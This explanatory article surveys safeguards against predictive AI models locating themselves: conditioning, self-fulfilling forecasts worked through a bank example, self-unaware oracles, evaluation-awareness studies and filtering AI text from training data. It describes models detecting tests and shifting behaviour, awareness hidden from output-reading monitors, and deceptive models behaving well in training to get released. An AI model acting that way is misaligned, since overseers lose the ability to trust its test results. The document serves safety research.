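# Safeguards for keeping predictive AI models from locating themselves

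## Predictors and the danger of self-location

A predictive AI model, or predictor, predicts its next observation from the ones it already has. Large language models start out as predictors, because developers first train them to predict how a text continues. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, hope that a very capable predictor could be both useful and safe, because it would have no aims of its own. People could ask it what a good scientist would write about a disease, or what a bank's customers will do next month.

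A predictive model locates itself when it works out which system it is, when it is running, and whether people are training, testing or using it. It can then take into account that people will read its answer and act on it, and the answer with the best expected score may be one that changes the world for the worse. Proposed safeguards include filtering the training text, hiding dates from the model, confining it to predicting human authors or a world before modern AI, changing what training rewards, and checking the model's answers against one another.

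### Language models as predictors

During training, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to raise this score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) identify this with the logarithmic scoring rule from forecasting theory in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. The rule is "strictly proper", so a forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance expects a higher score from saying 70% than from any other number.

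*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of what such a model predicts. A language model has access to the world only through the text in its training set. Someone wrote that text, a website published it, a crawler copied it, a filter kept it and a program split it into tokens. Hubinger and colleagues call this data-collection process the model's "camera". To predict well, the model needs some understanding of both the world and the camera. They argue that modelling the author alone would not be enough, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. The model has to estimate even the date of a text.

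People steer a predictor by conditioning it, which means giving it text or other observations, usually in a prompt, so that it predicts what would follow if they were real. The model infers what sort of world would have produced the text and continues accordingly. It infers past events as well as future ones. If somebody digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, for example, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. These inferences depend on what the model already knows. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that learns that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might guess that he went home to his family, while one that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there was an earthquake. In a reply under the forum version of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a coauthor described this backward inference as a way of thinking about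 predictors and did not expect to find it as a literal mechanism inside a network.

Developers can condition a predictor only on observations, not on the facts behind them, and this limit affects almost every safeguard. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an example from earlier work on extracting what a model knows, in which a camera points at a diamond in a vault. A model that predicts the camera's pictures will output a picture of a diamond whether the diamond stays in place or a thief takes it and puts a screen showing a diamond in front of the lens. Conditioning on the camera showing a diamond therefore does not rule out theft. Similarly, a developer can write a prompt in the form of a news report from 2040 which mentions that nobody ever built advanced AI, but the prompt establishes only that such a text appeared in the data. The text could be a short story, a hoax, or someone's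 attempt to get a prediction out of a language model. Developers can make their conditions more exact by attaching a web address and a date to every training text, but an address is also only an observation, and people can fake it.

Hubinger and colleagues saw a small example of this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it generated text saying that no single solution exists. When they presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model generated an announcement of a full solution and the start of an outline. The new heading changed the kind of document the model predicted. They could not tell whether the document would contain the model's best attempt at a solution or only the sort of thing such a report might claim.

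It is still unclear whether a given language model is a predictor in this sense. It might be a loose bundle of heuristics, or an agent that predicts well during training because that serves some other goal. Rubi Hudson, who co-wrote the paper, answered about a year later in *The Case for Predictive Models* that an understanding of causes is so useful for prediction that models must develop it before they can become dangerous. If they never do, people have more time to try other approaches. The predictor view fits base models best, and it is less clear how well it fits models after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant or agent. Hubinger and colleagues think that some post-training may be another way of conditioning, but they do not know when reinforcement learning from human feedback does something more complicated.

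### What self-location makes worse

Self-location is the core of situational awareness, the broader ability of a model to know facts about itself as a model and act on them. AI systems already show parts of this ability. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that these systems can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Researchers attribute four problems with predictors to self-location, or expect self-location to make them worse.

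One danger is that a model will predict what an AI would write. If a prompt calls for better work than people usually produce, the most likely author may be an AI, and a predictor that imitates a malign AI will reproduce its manipulations as well as it can. A model that knows that systems like itself exist, and how they work, can easily consider one of them as the possible author.

A predictor may also conclude that it is predicting its own output. This conclusion will often be correct, because people routinely feed a model's text back into it. Accuracy then no longer constrains what the model predicts, because whatever it outputs next is by definition the correct prediction.

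A self-fulfilling prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts. A model that accounts for how people will act on its answer can search for an answer that their reaction will make true.

In anthropic capture, a predictor comes to believe that its data come from a simulation. Whoever would run the simulation could then shape the predictor's forecasts, because the correct forecast inside a simulation is whatever its operators choose to do next.

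### A bank and its forecast

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, recounts how the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a run on a bank. A bank also makes a good worked example because the arithmetic is short.

Suppose that a bank fails with probability 5% if nobody reads the forecast. If a newspaper publishes a forecast *p*, some customers take fright and withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability

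f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9(3p² − 2p³).

The expression in brackets climbs slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again, so a mild warning does little and a dire one starts a run. If the newspaper prints 20%, the real chance of failure becomes about 14%, and the forecast was too high. If it prints 80%, the real chance becomes about 86%, and the forecast was too low. A forecast is still correct after publication only where f(p) = p. Such a value is called a fixed point. Subtracting p from f(p) and factoring gives

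(p − ½)(p² − p + 1/18) = 0,

which has three solutions: about 5.9%, exactly 50% and about 94.1%.

Log loss is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The expected log loss of a published forecast p, in nats, is −[f(p) ln p + (1 − f(p)) ln(1 − p)].

| Published forecast | Chance of failure once published | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 5.3% | 0.212 |
| 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.224 |
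| 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 94.1% | 94.1% | 0.224 |
| 96.6% | 94.7% | 0.212 |

If the predictor announces a 5.9% chance of failure, the bank will very probably survive, and if it announces 94.1%, the bank will very probably fail. The predictor expects to lose about 0.22 nats in both cases, because the log score rewards justified confidence and the two forecasts are equally confident. Accuracy alone therefore does not favour the bank's survival. If panic were slightly more thorough and the upper fixed point lay at 99%, the expected loss there would drop to 0.056 nats, and accuracy would favour the collapse. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) states the general problem: several values typically remain true once announced, and a predictor scored on outcomes can, in principle, pick whichever suits it. As a remedy, the paper explores having the predictor return a set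 of values rather than choose one.

The lowest loss is in the outermost rows of the table, where the forecasts are not fixed points. A printed forecast of 3.4% is overconfident, since the real chance is 5.3%, but printing it also lowers the real chance slightly, which reduces the expected loss by more than the overconfidence adds. Printing 96.6% gives the same loss, so survival and failure remain tied. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions on the scoring rule and on how the world reacts, the best-scoring forecast short of complete certainty is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations, which used simple linear reactions, errors above 5 to 10% were common. For questions with two outcomes, they found scoring rules that bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as one likes, but the stakes under these rules differ exponentially between one probability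 and another. For three or more outcomes, they showed that no proper scoring rule can do this.

These results are consistent with the older theory of scoring rules, which excluded such cases. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes the forecaster cannot influence the event.

The discussion so far assumes a predictor that takes the curve f into account. A predictor that assumes its forecast can't affect the bank will forecast 5% and be wrong by less than a percentage point, since publishing 5% raises the real chance to about 5.7%. Hubinger and colleagues consider it an open question which kind of predictor ordinary training produces. A model's own forecasts never influenced the old texts it trained on, so training didn't push it toward either accounting for its influence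 or ignoring it.

### The self-unaware oracle

If the danger begins when a predictor recognises itself, one could try to build a predictor with no concept of itself. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) gave an early version of this idea. It proposed an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whose model of the world gives no special label to the system itself or to any consequence of its running. Suppose the oracle runs on a supercomputer in Mexico. It may learn from news stories that an AI project is using that supercomputer, but it will not conclude "that project is me", because its model of the world contains no "me". Users would ask it questions in the third person. For example, they might ask for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years, and then try the cure themselves. Byrnes argued that manipulation, deception and self-preservation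 seem out of the question for a system that does not know it is a physical computation.

Byrnes saw that the first success could complicate later questions, because newspapers would widely cover the oracle in Mexico. If the system were then asked about a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the least improbable scenario might be that scientists in Mexico get the cure from their oracle. The system would then be predicting its own output without identifying the oracle as itself. Byrnes thought this was very unlikely to go badly, but he advised asking instead for a cure found by people with no access to any AI oracle, which is already a way of conditioning on a world without AI.

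Commenters challenged the premise. One reader granted that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe from the problems of agency, but said that nobody has any idea how to build one. Models can often predict the world better if they account for their own effects on it, so a search for accurate models may well find models that do this. In response, Byrnes withdrew his claim that any deterministic computation counts as self-unaware. He also accepted that an example he had given, an idealised computer that searches all possible programs for the one that best predicts the internet, might select a program that is itself self-aware.

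John Maxwell resumed the dispute that October in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), arguing that a predictor would by default treat itself like any other object and would have to learn about its own workings by observation, as a neuroscientist learns about brains. Evan Hubinger replied that machine learning favours simple models. A predictor with a good description of itself would otherwise store the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its description of a system that makes such predictions. Merging the two makes the model simpler, and the merged model identifies itself with the system it describes. Maxwell answered that most training data contain nothing about the model, so there may be little to merge. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much a model can learn about itself from its training data, which is partly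 an empirical question.

Keeping a predictor unaware of itself, even if it were possible, would not remove every danger. In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell considers a predictor with only a rough outside view of itself, and warns that a belief in superb predictors could be enough to produce self-fulfilling forecasts. In the bank example, the model might predict that a famous forecaster whom customers trust will announce 94.1%. It would then correctly predict failure without identifying itself as that forecaster.

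### How far careful conditioning reaches

Hubinger and colleagues suppose that developers have a genuine predictor and ask which observations to give it, rather than relying on its ignorance. They mainly recommend having it predict people doing difficult work in a world without powerful AIs. They think it is not enough for the model to disregard its own influence, because other predictors in the imagined world may be forecasting what it will say, and people may act on those forecasts.

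They also judged that the method could not scale to arbitrary capability. At best, it can produce what some group of highly capable people could accomplish in a reasonable time, such as five years. A request for more than that is itself strong evidence that the author of the requested work is an AI. They hoped that predictors within this limit would be good enough to help align the more capable systems that come after.

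A commenter on Hudson's essay doubted that careful conditioning would be worthwhile. Suppose GPT-6, pushed to its full ability, could speed up safety research tenfold. Careful conditioning gets less out of a model, so a laboratory that insisted on it might have to wait for GPT-8 to get the same help, and GPT-8 would be more dangerous. Hudson replied that the larger models are coming anyway, and that problems such as self-fulfilling predictions will come with them however people use them. The commenter's objection is serious for conditioning as a plan for safety research, but much weaker against studying the safeguards, since a powerful predictor could locate itself whatever its makers intend it for.

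The newest proposed safeguard constrains how the predictor is trained and leaves its knowledge alone. In a 2026 paper, Yoshua Bengio of the research organisation LawZero and his colleagues propose a "disinterested" predictor, one with no stake in what its answers bring about. It may forecast the effects of its own published answers, but training must never reward it for those effects, so every update depends only on a fixed dataset and the designers' initial beliefs. Where several self-fulfilling answers exist, separate code that people can audit chooses among them. For the bank, the predictor would estimate f(p) for each number the newspaper might print, and the code would pick 5.9% on stated grounds of safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier outline of the same programme, acknowledged that even an oracle doing its best to predict correctly can influence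 events. The 2026 paper proves that training will rarely produce a dangerous predictor. The proof assumes that such predictors are scarce to begin with and that training does not happen to concentrate on them. One essential component, which separates observed facts from mere claims in raw text, exists so far only as a list of requirements.

### Sorting the safeguards by what they remove

In the comments on his oracle, Byrnes observed that a predictor can steer events only if it knows what it is outputting and what effects that output will have. Some safeguards try to keep the model from gaining this knowledge. Developers can filter text about AI out of the training data, or train a "vintage model" only on text from before a chosen historical date. A model that has never encountered the idea of a machine that forecasts bank failures will find it hard to work out that it is producing such a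 forecast.

Removing the cues that would lead the model to use this knowledge takes less work than removing the knowledge itself. Developers can hide dates and signs of deployment, ask only for text by human authors, or describe a world without AI. The model may have learned a great deal about AI forecasters, but the prompt looks, for example, like the opening of a bank analyst's report.

Other proposals aim to remove the model's incentive to influence events. Myopic training rewards each answer only for its own immediate accuracy, so the model gains nothing by making later questions easier. A counterfactual oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer. Then the bank fails with probability 5% whatever the forecast, and a forecast of 94.1% would have an expected log loss of about 2.7 nats, compared with 0.2 for the honest 5%. Bengio and colleagues' training rule also aims to remove this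 incentive.

Consistency checks detect harm that would otherwise go unnoticed, but they don't remove the model's knowledge, cues or motive. Developers ask the model related questions and compare the answers. For example, they can ask how likely the bank is to fail if the newspaper prints the forecast, and how likely if it does not. If the answers are 94% and 5%, the forecast itself endangers the bank, and the newspaper can decide not to print it.

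## How a model can work out its own situation

A model can learn a lot about AI systems without connecting any of it to itself. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an example from philosophy. In it, Brad Pitt wakes up with severe amnesia and reads in a newspaper that the actor Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness. He now knows that Brad Pitt needs the medicine, but he will not look for it until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

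They accordingly define a situationally aware model as one that knows in technical detail how developers train, test and release models like it, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and understands that this knowledge is about itself. Their formal version turns the last condition into a test of behaviour: if the model's knowledge implies that a certain output would score best, the model gives that output. This makes acting on self-knowledge part of having it. Separating the two is more useful for judging safeguards, because a model may realise that it is being tested and do nothing about it.

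A predictor asked to forecast a bank failure may have learned that newspapers ask AI models for such forecasts. It may also infer that its prompt is one of these requests and that the newspaper will publish its forecast. It acts on that inference only if it then changes the forecast because of how customers will react.

### Facts about AI in the training text

Training text contains many facts about AI. The Pile, a public dataset for training language models, includes academic papers, web pages and code that describe AI development in detail. Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can use descriptions from its training text when the prompt doesn't repeat them, an ability they call out-of-context reasoning. They invented seven chatbots with simple habits and fine-tuned GPT-3, or trained it further, on descriptions of them. In one description, a chatbot named Pangolin answers in German.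 The researchers then asked the model, in English, how Pangolin would respond to a question, without giving an example of the behaviour.

After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model performed at most 6% of the tasks correctly, compared with 2% before the training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the grading. With 300 differently worded versions, accuracy rose to 17%. Real training text is more like this second case, since the same fact usually appears in many phrasings. In a harder test, the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine a document linking the company to Pangolin with another linking Pangolin to German. The best model scored 9%. These are very old models, and the trend with size matters more than the scores. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but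 larger ones were better at acting on them.

Training text also contains false and outdated claims about AI systems. In another experiment, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots, and examples of 40 of them showed which outlet was right. When one outlet was right 75% of the time, the model followed its descriptions for 92% of the remaining chatbots. A developer who planted a few false descriptions of AI in the training text might therefore not mislead a model for long.

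Berglund and colleagues also tested whether a model would use such a fact to get more reward. They trained copies of LLaMA-7B, a small model, to write film reviews as Pangolin, giving up to one point for a positive tone and ten points for writing in German. The prompt never mentioned German. Copies that had been trained on descriptions of Pangolin's habit of using German answered in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and their average reward reached 9.16. Control copies without those descriptions never found the bonus, and their average reward levelled off at about 0.94. So a model can act on a document about how its answers will earn reward. This did not require the model to identify itself as Pangolin, because the prompt specified whose answer to give.

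### Evidence scattered across documents

A model can also learn a fact that appears in no single training document. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance and direction from known cities to places with names like "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but none of the documents mentioned this. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a nearby city would not reveal the answer, and added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures. After training on about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities, the model could often name the country City 50337 was in and a food that people commonly ate there, without writing out any reasoning.

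When the researchers instead put up to 200 of these statements in the prompt, again without allowing written reasoning, GPT-3.5 failed. It had therefore probably worked out the cities during training, not while answering the question. The ability was inconsistent. In another task, the model saw only the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions, and it could later define some of the functions but never learned others. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them.

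If developers deleted every explicit description of AI training, the training data would still contain many indirect hints about the model's situation. Berglund and colleagues give the example that most of the documents come from American websites of the 2020s, a small and unrepresentative sample of all the places and times in which people have used language. A model that has some idea of how language models are built could explain this skew by supposing that it is a language model itself.

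The hidden-city experiment does not show that a model makes this inference about itself. A study by Betley and colleagues, cited in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), comes closer. Its models were fine-tuned on examples that showed a behaviour without describing it, yet they inferred what they were being taught and could describe it when asked.

### Signs of a test in the prompt

A model can learn from training what kinds of situation exist, but it has to work out from the prompt which one it is in now. In 2024 Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which covers seven components of situational awareness. In one of its tasks, the model reads a short text and has to say whether it comes from a test or from real use. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapted several of the dataset's tasks, added many others, and tested 18 models, the newest from 2025.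 It also tested three groups of people, 36 in total, on a smaller set of questions. The groups averaged between 62.7 and 66.7 points overall, and the median model scored 57.9. The median model did better than the people on only one of 13 abilities, which was recognising the stage it was in, such as testing or real use.

Needham and colleagues built a larger test of this one ability in 2025, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The best of nine models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work.

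In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with newer models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They sometimes asked 12 models directly whether a transcript came from a test, and sometimes asked about a clue, such as whether the person making the request already seemed to know what a good answer would look like. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest.

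They also found that these measurements are easy to distort. Needham and colleagues had chosen their questions to suit GPT-4.1 and then used them for every model, which understated some models' awareness by up to 0.08. Writing style also had an effect. When six models judged transcripts of one another's real work, all six found Claude Opus 4.5's the least test-like, and which model had produced a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in the judgements. The effect remained after another model rewrote the last nine messages. Some of what looks like test recognition may therefore be a reaction to a particular model's style.

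These scores measure what a model can detect when asked. The EvalDetectBench team treats them as an upper limit on what the model would notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which no study of this type has checked.

Some models remark, unprompted, that they are being tested. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "I think you're testing me" to its evaluators, as reported in Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Such remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, most often when the scenario was strange. Because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, Anthropic has begun to look for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity as well. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial set of notes on the company's findings for Claude Mythos Preview, reports such signs in about 29% of transcripts. Of individual conversation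 turns, 6.5% showed awareness only in the internal activity, 1.1% contained an explicit remark, and another 9.4% were unclear. By these figures, a monitor that read only the model's words would have missed about six in seven of the clear cases.

System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, show the same pattern in later models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models had. It described Claude Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness as significant and added that the model did not always mention this awareness. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, and it observed more of this reasoning in alignment tests, capability tests and games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on metagaming and warns readers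 to weigh the model's good test results against the findings on evaluation awareness.

None of these rates shows that awareness changes what a model does. OpenAI points out that metagaming is not harmful in itself, although a model needs it to get around monitoring. The best evidence that awareness affects behaviour comes from experiments that intervene inside the model. Li and colleagues cite several in which strengthening or suppressing a model's internal signal that it is being tested changed its behaviour in safety-relevant situations.

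### Recognising its own writing

A model that finds its own earlier output in the prompt has evidence that somebody is running it and feeding its words back to it. It can also infer that it is about to predict itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two earlier studies with opposite results on whether models can recognise their own writing. Panickssery and colleagues found that models have some ability to pick out their own text and can become very good at it with fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues, using other prompts, found that models chose the answer they considered best, whoever had written it.

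The strongest negative result comes from Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*. They had ten models write 2,000 texts of about 100 or 500 words, and asked each model which of the ten had written each text. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the same as chance. For the longer texts, they named a GPT or Claude model in 97.7% of their answers, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models also did badly when asked only whether they had written a text themselves. A model could score 90% by always answering no, but the average was 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones.

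In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) tested whether models recognize their own text by examining their probabilities instead of what they said. They measured entropy, which is lower when a model concentrates its probability on fewer possible next tokens. Five models from different developers answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

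The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference. G. and Lindsey traced when the difference appears using OLMo-3, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. The base model showed essentially no difference. It first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and only for text in the part of the conversation reserved for the assistant. Training on preferences between answers extended it to text in other positions, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened it further. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Ackerman and colleagues had seen a similar split in the smaller Llama-3-8B, whose post-trained version recognised its own text in a range of tasks while its base version did poorly.

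It is less clear exactly what the models recognise. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked the post-trained Llama-3.1-70B whether it had written various one-sentence summaries. It claimed its own with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 and almost never claimed text by humans. But it was about as likely to claim summaries by its own base version and by other post-trained models. It claimed 89% of the summaries it had written in the manner of a librarian, but only 5% of those it had written as a pirate. It was recognising the voice of the Assistant, the character that post-training teaches a model to play.

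This partly explains the disagreement. The ten models in the study by Bai and colleagues were all assistants, so a model that knows the Assistant's voice could tell their texts from a human's and still fail to pick out its own. The finer signal in the probabilities may not help much, because a model does not necessarily use it when asked who wrote a text. G. and Lindsey found that models can report that someone else has written the start of their answer, but that they do so through a different mechanism. Even the coarse ability to tell an assistant's text from a human's matters for a predictor, because a model that concludes that an AI assistant wrote the text so far will go on predicting an AI assistant.

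### Estimating the date

The date narrows down which AI systems exist and therefore which one a model could be. In one of its answers to Bai and colleagues, GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 as the writer of a text on the grounds that OpenAI had not yet released the model. That was true when its training text was written.

The verb tenses a model predicts can reveal roughly when its training text ends. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave 13 base models sentence openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb with that of a present or future form. They took the first year for which present and future forms were more likely as the model's current year. This estimate differed from the true end of the training data by about ten months on average, compared with 2.7 years for an older method based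 on how well a model predicts text from different periods. Questions about events and current facts revealed the year less clearly than verb tense did.

Base models do much worse when asked for the year directly. Across ten prompts, the base version of one OLMo2 model gave years that averaged 2011 and varied by about 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered every prompt with 2023, the last year in its training data. Knowledge of the year is also separate inside the model from the sense of time reflected in its verb tenses. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a false current year in the prompt, the models repeated it 94.6% of the time, but their verb tenses shifted to match it in only 1.7% of cases. Giving a model a false date may therefore change the year it states without changing the older sense of time reflected in its verb tenses.

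Even a perfect estimate of this kind gives only the date the training data ends, and people may use the model a year or more later. Models also tend to place that date too early. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares models' answers with the developers' dates. Claude Sonnet 4's answer was April 2024, against Anthropic's date of January 2025, and Claude 3 Opus's was 2021, against August 2023. A model can correct for the gap if it has learned that developers release models months after collecting the data, which is also in the training text.

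### What post-training adds

Post-training teaches a model some of these facts directly. Berglund and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for accurate statements about itself, whereas pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text, rewards it for matching what people wrote. Most of the ten models Bai and colleagues tested could identify their model family, even if not their exact version.

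Post-training can also unintentionally increase a model's awareness of its situation. Li and colleagues cite work in which metagaming emerged in OpenAI's o3 model from reinforcement learning meant only to improve its capabilities. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% over its training. A model rewarded for completing tasks can benefit from knowing how they will be graded. Berglund and colleagues suggested in 2023 that situational awareness from fine-tuning may be easier to control than awareness that emerges in pretraining, but the later results make that look optimistic, at least for reinforcement learning.

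### Whether predicting text rewards self-location

If pretraining also rewarded self-location, a developer could not avoid the problem by stopping at the base model. Hubinger and colleagues think that situational awareness barely affects how well a model predicts its training text, but that this can change once developers apply reinforcement learning. A commenter on the forum version of their paper objected that the benefit should grow as developers clean and curate their data more strictly, because a model that understands the curation can predict its results. The commenter also thought that a model could predict its own output wherever it appears in the training data, and could predict other AIs by examining its own workings. Someone defending the paper replied that situational awareness does matter in pretraining, but less than when a model acts directly in the world.

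Berglund and colleagues give an example of how curation could help a model work out its situation. Suppose developers delete any document that shares a run of 2,000 tokens with another, and the code for doing this is in the training data. If the first 1,999 tokens of a document match one the model has already been trained on, the model can infer that the next token must differ, since otherwise the document would have been deleted. The data might also include a paper listing the exact dates between which the developers collected text from each website, which would help with undated documents. The model benefits only if it infers that the paper or the code describes its own training data.

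The gains would be small, and a model that sees enough examples can get them by learning such patterns directly, without connecting them to the paper or the code. Berglund and colleagues accept that this may always happen first. They also suggest that a model could come to represent itself as a language model even if doing so didn't improve its accuracy, because a detailed picture of the world may be simpler with that fact than without it. Hubinger makes a similar argument from simplicity in the exchange with Maxwell.

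Others hold that a base model has no self to locate, because it can continue any author's text and none of those voices is its own. In a later forum discussion, one participant did not expect base models to become situationally aware by default, even if they were much more capable than today's. A model that became aware only after pretraining would have to recall its training documents in rich detail to reason about them. Another participant agreed and suggested that a self appears only when post-training singles out one character, which can then use what the model learned in pretraining to reason about how people made it.

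The experiments on self-recognition support this view for the models tested so far. Base models did not treat their own text differently from other models' text, and the difference appeared as soon as post-training began. But the largest of these models had about 70 billion parameters, and researchers do not know whether the result holds for much more capable ones. The experiments on verb tense also show that a base model can learn part of its situation without any incentive to locate itself. Predicting whether a sentence about 2023 needs "was" or "will" is an ordinary part of predicting text, and a model that does it well has learned roughly when its data end.

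## Removing text about AI from training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning what it is by removing documents about AI from its training data. The forum post *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* argues for this as a safeguard against a capable model with aims of its own that behaves well in training so that its developers will release it. To deceive them, the model has to know that it is an AI in training, how the training algorithm works, roughly what architecture it has, how release differs from training, and what its overseers are looking for. If they also inspect its internal activity, it needs some idea of how they do that. The post argues that a model almost certainly could not work this out from scratch, but that its training text contains much of it.

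A predictor needs fewer facts than this to locate itself. In the bank example, it only needs to have learned that some AI models make forecasts and to infer that its prompt may be a request to one of them.

The post's simplest proposal is to drop LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of alignment takes place, and every machine-learning paper on the main preprint server. This alone would remove about 80% of the relevant text, by the post's rough guess. Some authors already ask developers to leave their pages out of training data by adding a code called a "canary string", but this covers only pages whose authors know about the code.

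### How filters find the text

Dropping whole websites misses the novels, newspaper articles and film reviews that also describe AI, so a thorough developer has to filter by content. The method that takes the least computation is to search for words on a list. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) used a list of 685 terms. About a third of them are each enough to remove a document, including the names of AI companies and safety organisations, fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and technical terms such as "large language model". The rest remove a document only if it contains both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot" or "AI", and a threatening or suspicious term, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction".

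The combination rule lets through much neutral text about AI, such as a cheerful article about a robot that sorts parcels. But it would probably remove a report on a robot football match, because "goals" is on the list of suspicious nouns. It presumably also catches articles about electrical equipment that mention a "transformer", since that is the name of the standard language-model architecture. Tice and colleagues accepted such errors because they wanted to miss as little as possible. They labelled 529 documents by hand and aimed for a list that would catch all 230 of those depicting non-human minds in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the training data. Since they fitted the list to these documents, its success on them is weak evidence of how much it misses elsewhere. They consider the method good enough for an experiment but probably unsuitable for commercial models.

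A trained classifier can sort documents by what they are about instead of only by which words they contain, but running one over an entire training set takes a lot of computing power. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) therefore combined a word list with a classifier to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. The word list picked out the roughly 8% of pretraining documents that contained at least two suspicious terms, and a small classifier then checked only those. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model.

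A classifier that does well in testing can still make a poor filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate on their test documents. But when they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, differed too much from real web pages. A developer who filters text about AI would have the same trouble telling in advance whether the filter works.

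When a long article on banking mentions AI in one sentence, all these filters must either delete the whole article or keep the sentence. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters single tokens instead. In one version, called loss masking, the model still reads the unwanted tokens but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them. Loss masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something from the tokens it reads. Replacing the tokens prevents this, but it leaves many placeholders in the training text that show where something was hidden.

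To find the tokens to filter, Rathi and Radford labelled a sample using features inside an existing language model, then trained a small classifier to label the rest. They tested the method by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

### Models trained without text about AI

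Tice and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on removing text about AI, although they were not studying self-location. They tested whether training on text about badly behaved AIs makes a model behave badly when it plays the part of an AI, an effect known as self-fulfilling misalignment. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model was pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then trained on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents in a later stage called "midtraining". For one model, they used a word list to filter out text about AI, which removed 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, and they replaced it with repeats of other documents.

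Other models were trained on unfiltered text plus AI-generated documents, which made up about 1% of the training data. These documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, describe an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI behaves well in one version of the documents and badly in the other.

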